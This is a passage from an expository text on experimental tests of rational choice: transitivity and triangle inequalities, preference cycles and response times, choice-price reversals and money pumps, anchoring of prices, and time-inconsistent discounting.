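When the person must always choose one of the two options, P(z,x) = 1 − P(x,z), and we can write the condition in its usual form, known as the triangle inequality:

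P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

The adviser's three probabilities of 2/3 add up to exactly 2, so she passes this test even though her majority choices fit no ranking. Another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time, which means he chooses C over A 30% of the time. His majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is more than 2, so no mixture of rankings can explain his choices.

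Five options form ten triples, and each triple has two triangle inequalities, one for each direction around it, for a total of 20. If choice probabilities satisfy all 20, some mixture of strict rankings could have produced them. With six or more options, satisfying the triangle inequalities no longer guarantees this.

A person can fail the test without having cyclic preferences. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) describes someone with the fixed ranking x, y, z who makes mistakes 5% of the time between x and y and between y and z, but 25% of the time between x and z. The probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and z over x add up to 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, which breaks the inequality.

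Passing the test also doesn't prove that preferences are transitive. Someone whose preferences form a fixed cycle, but who errs on a third of choices, produces the same three probabilities as the adviser.

### A second look at the evidence

In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution. After they corrected it, only one of his participants violated weak stochastic transitivity by more than chance could easily explain. Few researchers noticed the correction, and Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still cited Tversky's result as evidence against transitivity or rational choice. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson reanalysed the data with Bayesian methods and sided with Tversky, but the models they compared did not include mixtures of rankings.

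Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequalities to the same data. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one inequality, but only one participant did so by a statistically significant margin. The participant whose choices I listed above narrowly broke six of the 20 inequalities. In the triple a, c, e, for example, 43 of the 60 choices followed the cycle. A mixture of rankings would produce at most 40 on average, and chance could easily account for the difference.

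They then ran a new experiment with 18 students whom they had not screened. Each student chose 20 times within every pair from three sets of gambles:

- Tversky's gambles, with prizes adjusted for inflation to between $22.40 and $28.
- Five cash gambles with equal average winnings.
- Five gambles for prizes such as sandwiches, films and paperbacks.

Only one student violated the inequalities significantly, and did so with both sets of cash gambles. Two violations in 54 sets of choices is about what chance alone would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues also analysed 107 datasets that pooled choices from many people, and found significant violations in four.

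Counting cycles would have suggested a different conclusion. In 20 rounds of ten choices, a student could produce at most 100 cyclic triples, and one who chose by tossing a coin would average about 50. One student's choices among a set of cash gambles produced 55 but still fit a mixture of rankings. The student who violated the inequalities produced only 29 and 46. Many cycles may therefore mean only that someone has no strong preferences, especially as the experiment did not let students say they were indifferent.

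These results show that most of the data can be explained without cyclic preferences, but they don't show that people lack such preferences. In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly chosen patterns that no mixture of rankings could produce. But it cannot detect cyclic preferences in people who make so many mistakes that their choices satisfy the inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit the data, but they prefer the simpler explanation.

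### Gambles built to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, took up Tversky's advice to start from a theory. They used a mathematical paradox that Steinhaus and Trybula had described in 1959. Suppose a broker earns a bonus for picking whichever of two independent investments pays more:

- A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise.
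- B always pays $3 million.
- C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

A beats B with probability 2/3, and B beats C with probability 2/3. C beats A if C pays $5 million, or if C pays $2 million and A pays $1 million, so C beats A with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. A broker who wants the bonus should therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox as a template for gambles with three equally likely prizes. They asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to choose within every pair from 11 triples of gambles, then repeated all the questions after a break. One triple was a control with a more conventional design. Each student played out one randomly selected decision for money, rather than being paid for picking the winner. The following triple produced the most cycles.

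| Gamble | Three equally likely prizes | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

In this triple, 59 students chose in a cycle the first time and 60 the second time. Most of those who did preferred Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Across the ten main triples, 26.5% of the patterns were cycles, compared with 6% in the control.

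Changing rankings are a poor explanation for the triple in the table. If a person draws a new ranking for each choice, the triangle inequality limits the chance of completing any particular cycle to (2/3)³, or about 30%. The most common cycle accounted for 59% of the patterns the first time and 42% the second time. Errors could produce cycles more often than this limit, but only in special circumstances. For example, someone with a fixed ranking who never errs on two of the pairs but tosses a coin for the third will complete a cycle half the time.

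Repetition provides further evidence. Over the ten main triples, students gave the same three answers both times in 366 cases, and 117 of these were cycles. If everyone had tossed coins, we would expect about 125 repeated patterns, including about 31 cycles. The 51 students who changed their answers least averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, while the other 49 averaged 4.6.

Butler and Pogrebna also asked students to rank all three gambles in each triple. If every choice comes from a fixed mixture of rankings, a gamble cannot be ranked first more often than it is chosen over either of the others. Students ranked Y first 48.5% of the time but chose it over Z only 35.5% of the time, which counts against any such mixture. This does not prove that the preferences within pairs were cyclic, because adding a third gamble may have changed how the students saw the other two. For example, a safe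 £10 may look more attractive beside two risky gambles than beside one.

The students' cycles mostly ran in the opposite direction to the broker's, so the paradox does not explain the students' choices, although it helped Butler and Pogrebna find suitable gambles. When they made small changes to the prizes, setting X to £15, £15 and £5, and Z to £30, £3 and £3, the number of cycles fell from 119 out of 200 to 42.

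In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) repeated their design with many more choices per person. Participants answered each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Birnbaum's model assumes that a person's preferences stay the same within a session but may change between sessions, and that each pair has its own error rate. If someone answers the same question differently within a session, one of the answers must therefore be an error. If the error rate is e, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so someone who gives different answers 18% of the time has an error rate of 10%. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Birnbaum has argued that Butler and Pogrebna's results could be explained by people making errors and switching between rankings that are each transitive.

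### Using response times to identify errors

This dispute cannot be settled from choice frequencies alone, because error rates are unknown. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also use how long people take to choose. Psychologists have long known that people answer easy questions faster and more accurately than hard ones, so a choice that goes against someone's preference is more likely to be slow.

Their test asks whether a person chose x at least as often as y among all the choices made within one second, within two seconds, and within every other time limit. If so, and if x was strictly ahead for at least one limit, the person prefers x to y on average. In symbols, let G(x,y,t) be the probability that the person chooses x over y and takes no longer than t to do so. The condition is

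G(x,y,t) ≥ G(y,x,t) for every t.

To see why this works, let V be the strength of the person's preference for x over y at the moment of choice, negative when the person prefers y. Stronger preferences produce faster choices, so each time limit corresponds to some strength s. The condition then means that, for every s, V is above s at least as often as it is below −s. Strong preferences for x are therefore at least as common as equally strong preferences for y, so the average of V cannot be negative.

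The test also allows for rankings that change. If someone scores the options differently each day, the average strength of preference for x over y is x's average score minus y's. These differences cannot form a cycle. Suppose the adviser's three locations are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to her each day, from closest to farthest. She prefers A to B by one point on Mondays and Fridays, but prefers B to A by two points on Wednesdays. Her Wednesday choices should therefore be the fastest, and A will fail the test against B although she chooses A twice as often as B.

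Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people made 200 choices each among gambles similar to Tversky's, while lying in a brain scanner. Two participants in the scanner experiment show how the test separates similar records. The gambles they faced included these:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
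| 1 | $500 | 29% |
| 2 | $475 | 32% |
| 3 | $450 | 35% |
| 4 | $425 | 38% |
| 5 | $400 | 41% |

One participant chose gamble 1 over gamble 2 in 55% of trials, 2 over 3 in 80%, and 3 over 1 in 60%. The response times confirmed only the first two preferences, so the cycle could be due to error. The other participant chose 5 over 4 in 65% of trials, 4 over 3 in 90%, and 3 over 5 in 60%. This participant's response times confirmed all three preferences, and therefore the cycle.

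For an average participant, the test could determine every preference in 21% of the possible loops of gambles in the larger experiment and 54% in the scanner experiment. Of these loops, 19% and 14% respectively were cycles. Among the loops that violated weak stochastic transitivity, the test confirmed 19% as cyclic preferences in the larger experiment and 40% in the scanner experiment. The rest might be due to error or to cyclic preferences the test could not confirm.

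A 2024 version by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues adds a simpler check of whether errors caused most violations of weak stochastic transitivity. If they did, nearly every violation should include at least one pair on which the participant was slow. But 54% of the violations in the larger experiment and 90% in the scanner experiment involved only pairs on which the participant was faster than usual.

In the confirmed cycles, people's choices in a series of small exchanges often conflicted with their choice in a single large one. For example, they repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance for a much larger prize. This is the reverse of Tversky's pattern, so his rule cannot explain these cycles, but a similar rule with prize and chance swapped could.

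The test assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. But a person might also choose quickly because a shortcut, such as looking only at the prizes, makes the decision easy. Tversky thought his participants used such shortcuts, which usually approximate what a person wants but can fail on specially designed options. Response times can show that a cyclic pattern is systematic, but not whether the person would stand by it after more thought.

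### Recent tests

Later studies suggest that cyclic preferences are limited to some people and some ways of presenting the options. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues, 2024) compared threshold rules like Tversky's with a model that adds up differences between attributes. A version of the additive model that allows intransitive choices fit better for about 20% of participants. Most participants whose choices strongly supported this version also provided strong evidence against transitive models.

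*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice*, published in *Psychological Review* in July 2026, reports three experiments, including a preregistered replication. The experiments found violations of transitivity using the statistical method that Regenwetter and colleagues had recommended. Participants were much more likely to choose transitively when the display helped them evaluate each option as a whole, as Tversky's comparison with political campaigns would suggest.

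If the way options are displayed can create or remove a cycle, an observer who sees a cycle learns something about how the person compares options in that setting. The observer needs more evidence to predict what the same person will choose from a different display.

### From choices to trades

These experiments isolate the choice between each pair of gambles well. Because only a few randomly selected choices count for money, participants have no reason to take one gamble in the hope of exchanging it for another later. They also can't be choosing in a circle because they enjoy trading back to where they started, since they make no trades. However, this means the experiments don't show participants paying to exchange a gamble they started with and eventually buying it back.

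Suppose Tversky's participant starts with e, and a dealer offers him trades for d, c, b, a and then e again. If he accepted each trade as often as he chose that gamble in the experiment, and his decisions were independent, he would complete the loop about 37% of the time. He might refuse if the dealer charged a fee, or if he noticed that he was being offered a gamble he had just given up. Tversky cites earlier evidence that people tend to revise their choices when someone shows them that the choices are intransitive.

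Even a completed loop of trades would not show whether the participant's preferences were cyclic or just changing over time. The adviser would pay to swap A for C on a Friday, C for B the next Wednesday, and B for A the following Monday. She would then have A again and less money, although her preferences were transitive every day.

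## Experiments that compare choices with stated prices

People also reveal preferences when they name prices. If someone would sell one bet for $5 and another for $3, this suggests that he prefers the first. But in experiments by psychologists and economists, people's direct choices between bets often don't match the prices they put on the same bets. In a choice-price reversal, someone chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other.

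The classic pair combines a likely small win with an unlikely large one. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students bets in points, which they later converted into money. One student faced this pair:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result | His selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 400 points (35 chances in 36) | 100 points (1 in 36) | 386 | 400 |
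| Long shot | 1,600 points (11 in 36) | 150 points (25 in 36) | 385 | 550 |

He chose the safer bet all three times he saw the pair, but he wanted 150 points more for the long shot.

### Trades that would exploit a reversal

In an interview after the experiment, which Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, Sarah Lichtenstein talked the student through a money pump.

| Trade | He gives | He receives | His points so far |
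|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 points | Long shot | −550 |
| 2 | Long shot | Safer bet | −550 |
| 3 | Safer bet | 401 points | −149 |

He agreed to each trade, though he noticed during the second that he was losing money. At the end he owned neither bet, as at the start, but he had lost 149 points. He then conceded that he might change one of his answers, but he still said he would be happier playing the safer bet.

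The first trade has a weakness because it requires the student to buy the long shot. He had named only the lowest price at which he would sell it, and people often demand more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it. A different trade avoids this problem. Suppose he already owns the long shot. He swaps it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and sells that for 401 points. He has then given up the long shot for 401 points, although he had said he would not sell it for less than 550.

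Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students in this experiment. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused to change anything.

### How often people reverse

Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted the effect from their earlier finding that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the chances of winning, while the prices they put on bets depended mostly on the amounts at stake. They therefore looked for pairs in which the chances favoured one bet and the amounts favoured the other.

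In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 173 students made imaginary choices within 12 pairs of bets and named selling prices for the bets about an hour later. Some bets appeared in two pairs, so the researchers reported only six pairs that had no bets in common. The other six gave almost the same results. Across the six reported pairs, 127 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. Students also rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The ratings averaged about 3 and were as high for reversals as for consistent answers, so indifference is a poor explanation for the reversals.

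In the second experiment, students named the most they would pay for each bet instead of the least they would accept. Reversals became less common, mainly because prices for long shots fell. These prices averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value in the first experiment and 4 cents below it in the second. The second experiment also used 49 varied pairs of bets, which helped to show what influenced choices and prices. Students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% when it carried the smaller one. The possible loss had no such effect on prices. Increasing the long shot's prize relative to the safer bet's raised the long shot's relative price but did not affect choices.

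The third experiment used real payments and a pricing procedure designed to reward honesty. The student named a selling price, and a roulette wheel then generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the offered amount. Otherwise he played it. Naming too high a price could therefore make him miss an offer he would have liked to accept, and naming too low a price could force him to sell for less than he thought the bet was worth.

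Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972). A professional dealer ran the game, and 44 players completed it with their own money, using chips worth 5, 10 or 25 cents. Each game lasted one to four hours. The largest win was $83.50 and the largest loss was $82.75.

The casino game also included pairs of unfavourable bets, one with a likely small loss and the other with an unlikely large loss. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected the opposite pattern for these pairs, because players who focused on the amounts would pay too much to avoid the large loss. Players chose the bet with the large loss 112 times, and in 85 of these cases they gave it the worse price. They chose the bet with the small loss 236 times, and gave it the worse price in 46 of them. This helps to rule out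 the idea that players named high prices just to keep more bets to play, since doing so would have worked against the pattern for unfavourable bets. However, the analysis left out 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly because the player had treated one bet as worth paying for and the other as worth paying to avoid.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists Grether and Plott reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected that preference reversals occurred because earlier participants had too little reason to think carefully, or because winnings from early bets had changed their attitude to later ones. They paid one group a fixed $7. The other group played for real money, but only one randomly selected answer counted, so no one's wealth changed during the experiment. The reversals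 persisted in both groups.

The table shows how often people put a higher price on the bet they had rejected, both after choosing the safer bet and after choosing the long shot. The casino figures cover only the favourable bets.

| Experiment | Stakes | Reversed after choosing the safer bet | Reversed after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, first | Imaginary, selling | 83% | 6% |
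| Lichtenstein and Slovic, second | Imaginary, buying | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, third | Real, selling | 56% | 11% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, casino | Own money, selling | 81% | 10% |
| Grether and Plott, fixed pay | $7, selling | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, real bets | Real, selling | 70% | 13% |

In Grether and Plott's experiment, this kind of reversal was about equally common in the two groups as a share of all pairs, at 27% with fixed pay and 25% with real bets. Real money seems to have made the effect stronger, but people playing for money chose the safer bet less often, so they had fewer chances to reverse.

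Grether and Plott also tested whether the word "sell" made people bargain. They asked some participants for the exact sum that would be as good as the bet, without mentioning a sale, and reversals occurred about as often. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews two further experiments by sceptical economists. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the stakes, and Reilly put the participants' money on their desks at the start. Reversals were somewhat less frequent in both experiments, but the effect remained.

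### Can mistakes explain the pattern?

Simple carelessness should produce reversals in both directions, and Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model of it. Suppose that people truly prefer the safer bet in a share p of cases, whether they are choosing or pricing, and sometimes give the wrong answer. Choices and prices may have different error rates. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of all responses in which people

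- chose the safer bet and priced it higher (a),
- chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher (b),
- chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher (c),
- chose the long shot and priced it higher (d).

If the errors are independent, the unknown error rates cancel out and leave

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)].

The left side cannot exceed 0.25 for any share p, but the right side did in all three of Lichtenstein and Slovic's laboratory experiments. They therefore set p to one half, the value that brings the model closest to the data. The two kinds of reversal should then be equally common (b = c), but a statistical test ruled this out in all three experiments.

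In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed existing experiments and reached a different conclusion. They found that when participants had a financial incentive to reveal their true preferences, a model of stable preferences with random error fit the data as well as any model could. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that the same kind of model is rejected for purely hypothetical bets, but not when people play the bets out, even without payment.

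The casino results show how this is possible. For the unfavourable bets, the formula gives about 0.04. All four frequencies then fit a model in which players preferred the likely small loss in 96% of cases, chose wrongly 31% of the time and priced wrongly 18% of the time. The favourable bets also fit reasonably well, but only if players almost never priced wrongly and chose wrongly about 43% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that no reasonable error rates could explain the casino results. Asking each question several times, as in the experiments on repeated choices, would have settled whether errors could explain them, but the casino players answered each question only once.

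Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people took significantly longer to choose between two bets when their prices later contradicted the choice. These choices may have been mistakes, or the two bets may have seemed almost equally good. Either way, a reversal does not always mean that someone firmly prefers one bet when choosing and the other when pricing.

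### A cycle or a misleading price

A systematic reversal could still have two causes. If the student's prices reflect his preferences, then he prefers the long shot to 475 points, and 475 points to the safer bet. Since he also prefers the safer bet to the long shot, his preferences form a cycle of the kind regret theory predicts. Alternatively, the preferences behind his choices may be transitive, and his prices may not reflect them accurately.

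Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, first published in 1990, found a way to separate these explanations. They asked people to choose between the two bets, to price each bet, and to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. They then analysed the reversals in which the sum happened to lie between the two prices, as 475 lies between 400 and 550. For the student, the possible results would be:

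| Choices involving 475 points | Explanation | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot over the sum, and the sum over the safer bet | Cyclic preferences | 10% |
| The sum over both bets | Price of the long shot too high | 66% |
| Both bets over the sum | Price of the safer bet too low | 6% |
| The sum over the long shot, and the safer bet over the sum | Both prices wrong | 18% |

About nine in ten reversals therefore came from prices that were inconsistent with the same person's choices between bets and money. Some of the remaining tenth may have been mistakes, since one wrong choice can complete a cycle.

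The inconsistency came mainly from the price of the long shot, which fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's account. They argued that someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards, but not far enough. The long shot needs a much larger adjustment than a bet that almost always wins. The student explained his price of 550 by saying that he had about a one in three chance of winning 1,600 points, but he left out the 150 points he would probably lose. A direct choice has no such starting point, because people can compare the two bets' chances and amounts with each other.

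### Can the pricing procedure be trusted?

In the 1980s, Charles Holt, as well as Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, objected that people with a single transitive ranking of all gambles might appear to reverse their preferences because of how experimenters paid them. Braga notes that the usual argument for honest pricing relies on the independence axiom, and that this apparently went unnoticed for over a decade. This axiom of expected utility theory requires that if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble does not change the preference.

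Many people violate the independence axiom. They prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Suppose such a person answers four questions, knowing that one will be picked at random to count and that three of them pay nothing whatever he answers. The fourth offers a certain $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. Because this question has only a one-in-four chance of counting, taking the certain sum gives him a 25% chance of $3,000, and taking the gamble gives him a 20% chance of $4,000. If he considers the experiment as a whole, he will take the gamble, although he would have taken the certain sum if that had been the only question.

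The random offer in the pricing procedure creates a similar problem. Someone who names a price of $5 is choosing a lottery in which he receives the offer if it is at least $5 and plays the bet otherwise. If his preferences violate independence, the price that gives him his favourite lottery may differ from the sum he finds exactly as good as the bet.

This could explain some reversals, but they also occur without these payment rules. Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment used no random offers or real bets, yet it produced the highest rate of all. Reversals also occurred in Grether and Plott's fixed-pay group, whose members had nothing to gain from any particular answer. But people may not bother to think about hypothetical questions, so Tversky and colleagues also used real bets with a simpler rule. Participants might play either the bet they had chosen or the one they had priced higher.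 The experimenters still picked the question at random, but the prices affected only which bet participants played, so there was no random offer to reason about. Reversals were still common under this rule.

### When experimenters carried out the trades

The student's money pump took place only in conversation, but several economists have since carried out such trades to see whether losing money would make people consistent. In 1985, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien found that the trades made reversals smaller in dollar terms but not much less frequent.

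Chu and Chu reported a stronger effect in 1990. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe how participants in the experiment who gave inconsistent answers had to complete a series of trades that lost them money. When they faced the same bets again, and lost money each time they reversed, they quickly learned to give answers that no one could exploit. Because the trades were compulsory, the experiment shows how people changed their answers after losing money, but not whether they would have accepted the trades freely.

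Participants may have learned only how to beat this particular game, which researchers can test by giving them new questions. Chu and Chu's participants also avoided reversals with new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that the lesson carried over to hypothetical lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where no one could lose money. The main change was that people put lower prices on the long shots. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren obtained similar results by explaining money pumps with examples, without taking anyone's money.

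So people had learned more than a set of safe answers, but they had not necessarily discovered what they preferred. A rule such as "don't ask much for a long shot" would produce the same improvement. Cherry and Shogren found that their participants also put lower values on unlikely prizes outside the choice-price experiments, where they had no earlier choice to be consistent with. If the original prices were too high, as the experiment with fixed sums suggests, the lower values may have been a correction, but they may also have come from a caution that people would apply to good and bad long shots alike.

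*The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) reports repeated auctions in which participants saw the market price after each round. Preference reversals appeared in the first round, with and without financial incentives. After five repetitions, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and reversals were no more common in the predicted direction than in the other. Repeating the individual pricing procedure five times did not have the same effect, so practice alone was not enough.

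Loomes, Starmer and Sugden suspected that the auction itself had lowered the prices of long shots. This kind of auction sets the market price from the lower end of the sellers' prices. If unsure sellers copy the last market price, their prices will drift downwards. Prices for long shots will drift furthest because sellers can be less sure what a long shot is worth. Cox and Grether's data showed that sellers' prices did follow earlier market prices.

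Loomes and colleagues set the market price at the median to remove this bias. They divided 175 people into groups of five or seven and ran six rounds of buying and selling auctions for two bets, an 81% chance of £4 and a 19% chance of £18. At the end, each person chose once between the bets.

| Prices compared with the final choice | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
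|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 people | 10 people |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 people | 19 people |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 people | 10 people |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 people | 12 people |

When people sold bets, reversals became somewhat less lopsided, but their total number rose slightly, from 59 to 61. When people bought bets, almost nothing changed. The same six rounds did reduce the gap between buying and selling prices, so participants learned something from the market, but they didn't learn to price the bets in the order in which they would choose them.

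### Sensible prices with an arbitrary starting point

Stated prices can also depend on a number unrelated to the goods. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of six products, and then named the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet nearly all the students priced the keyboard above a trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one.

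In another experiment, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec played people an unpleasant noise through headphones, then asked some of them whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need to hear it again. The first group demanded about 40 cents on average and the second about 60. In both groups, people asked for more when the noise would last longer. The researchers called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". The first number influenced the general level of someone's prices, but those prices followed a sensible order. Loomes and colleagues note that the influence persisted when people repeated the pricing in a market.

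Later experiments found weaker effects. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a difference between groups that was about half as large and not statistically significant. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine for an obviously random price, and found no effect in a large sample. A 2021 review by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides pooled many such studies and found a moderate effect overall. An irrelevant number can probably shift prices in some settings, but the large differences among the keyboard buyers don't reliably show by how much.

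An observer could not detect this inconsistency from one person's price list. Someone might ask 30 cents for a short noise, 40 for a longer one and 50 for the longest, or might ask 50, 60 and 70, and either list fits a single ranking. The observer must vary the starting number. Asking the same person twice is unreliable, because people remember their first answers and try to stay consistent with them. Researchers therefore give different starting numbers to randomly chosen groups and compare the average prices. This can show that the starting number changed people's prices, but not which individuals it influenced or what any of them would have asked without it.

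## Experiments with choices made at different dates

People can also contradict themselves when only the date of a choice changes. For example, a person might wait an extra day for a second apple when both dates are far off, but not when they are near.

Suppose Ana values a future payment by dividing the amount by 1 + 0.1d, where d is the number of days until it arrives. She can have $60 on day 30 or $100 on day 40.

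| Day of choice | Value of $60 on day 30 | Value of $100 on day 40 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60/4 = 15 | 100/5 = 20 | $100 |
| 25 | 60/1.5 = 40 | 100/2.5 = 40 | Neither |
| 30 | 60/1 = 60 | 100/2 = 50 | $60 |

Her formula assigns a number to every dated payment, so her preferences on any one day fit a single ranking, and an observer who questioned her only on that day would find no contradiction. But she prefers the later, larger payment on day 0 and switches to the earlier, smaller one on day 30. The extra ten days always add 1 to the divisor. On day 0 this raises the divisor from 4 to 5, which reduces the value by a fifth, but on day 30 it raises the divisor from 1 to 2, which halves the value.

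### Discount functions

Economists call a rule for reducing the value of delayed rewards a discount function. In their standard model, each day of waiting removes the same proportion of the value. If a share δ remains after one day, then x dollars in d days are worth x × δᵈ. On any day t up to day 30, the value of the $60 divided by the value of the $100 is

60δ³⁰⁻ᵗ / 100δ⁴⁰⁻ᵗ = 0.6/δ¹⁰.

The date t cancels out, so the preference can never reverse. Someone with a δ above about 0.95 prefers the $100 on every day, and someone with a lower δ always prefers the $60.

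The economist Robert Strotz analysed people who abandon their own plans in an article of 1955–56, and the psychologist George Ainslie used a curve like Ana's, called a hyperbola, to explain impulsive behaviour in 1975. Economists now mostly use a simpler version, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in 1968. David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to saving. If u₀ is the satisfaction a person gets today and u₁, u₂ and so on are the amounts on later days, then the value today is

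u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

A β below 1 lowers the value of every reward that is not immediate, which produces what economists call present bias. If β is ½ and δ is 1, $60 at once is worth 60 and $100 later is worth 50. Before the $60 is available, the two are worth 30 and 50. This person would switch to preferring the $60 only on day 30, whereas Ana starts to prefer it after day 25.

### A loop of two trades

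Suppose Ana starts with a claim to $60 on day 30. On day 0, a trader offers to swap it for a claim to $100 on day 40, for a fee of $4. The swap is worth $5 to her, so she accepts. On day 30, the trader offers to swap her new claim for $60 immediately, for a fee of $9. This swap is now worth $10 to her, so she accepts again. She receives $60 on day 30, as she would have without trading, but has paid $13 in fees.

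Ana's loop, unlike the stamp collector's, needs only two trades, because her ranking on day 30 contradicts her ranking on day 0. An observer can distinguish the two cases by offering all the trades on the same day. The collector would complete the loop again, but on day 0 Ana would refuse to pay to get her old claim back.

Foresight protects Ana, as it may protect the academic with three contracts. If she knows on day 0 that she will swap back, she has no reason to pay the first fee. But she would still pay up to $5 for a claim to $100 that she could not exchange later. Her offer to pay for that restriction can therefore reveal a conflict in her preferences even though she never makes the swaps.

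### Why one day of questions is not enough

An experimenter in a hurry might ask on day 0 about both $60 now against $100 in ten days, and $60 in 30 days against $100 in 40. Ana would take the $60 in the first case and the $100 in the second. This does not yet show that she will change her mind. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties:

- Stationarity means that, on a given day, adding the same delay to both payments does not change which one a person prefers.
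- Time invariance means that a person's preferences depend on how far away payments are, and not on the calendar. Someone who would rather have $60 now than $100 in ten days would say the same next month.
- Time consistency means that a person's preference between two payments on fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach.

Ana uses the same formula every day, so her preferences are time invariant. They are neither stationary nor time consistent.

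Any two of the properties imply the third. To see why, suppose an experimenter finds the smallest delayed payment for which someone would give up $100 in each of these cases:

- a: in week 0, for $100 now or more in week 1;
- b: in week 0, for $100 in week 4 or more in week 5;
- c: in week 4, for $100 now or more in week 5.

Stationarity requires a = b, time invariance requires a = c, and time consistency requires b = c. If any two hold, so does the third.

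Questions on a single day reveal only a and b, so an experimenter can wrongly infer time inconsistency or fail to detect it. Someone whose rent is due on day 31 may prefer $60 on day 30 to $100 on day 40, although they would rather wait ten days for $100 than have $60 today. This breaks stationarity but not time consistency, because on day 30 they will still want the $60. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues from a similar example about wine that stationarity, unlike time consistency, has no intuitive appeal. Someone else may answer both questions patiently in week 0 but become impatient in week 4 because their car has broken down, and their earlier answers would not reveal the change.

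### Asking the same students again

Halevy measured all three numbers for first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students met every week anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. In some lists of choices, they decided between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. Other lists used a tenth of these sums. Four weeks after the first session, they chose again between an immediate payment and one a week later. A coin toss then decided whether these choices or their earlier ones about the same two weeks would count.

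Students who knew about the coin toss might have repeated their earlier answers to avoid risk. So in a second experiment, Halevy did not tell students they would choose again, and only their later choices counted. The table shows the results for the $100 lists.

| Pattern of answers | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three properties | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Time consistent only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
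| Stationary only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Time invariant only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| None of the three | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

Ana belongs in the fourth row, but only 8 of the 176 students were, like her, both time invariant and present-biased. In the first experiment, 66 students had stationary preferences in week 0, but 25 of them later changed their answers. The other 51 did not have stationary preferences, but 15 of them gave the same answers later. Using stationarity to test for consistency would therefore have misclassified 40 of the 117 students.

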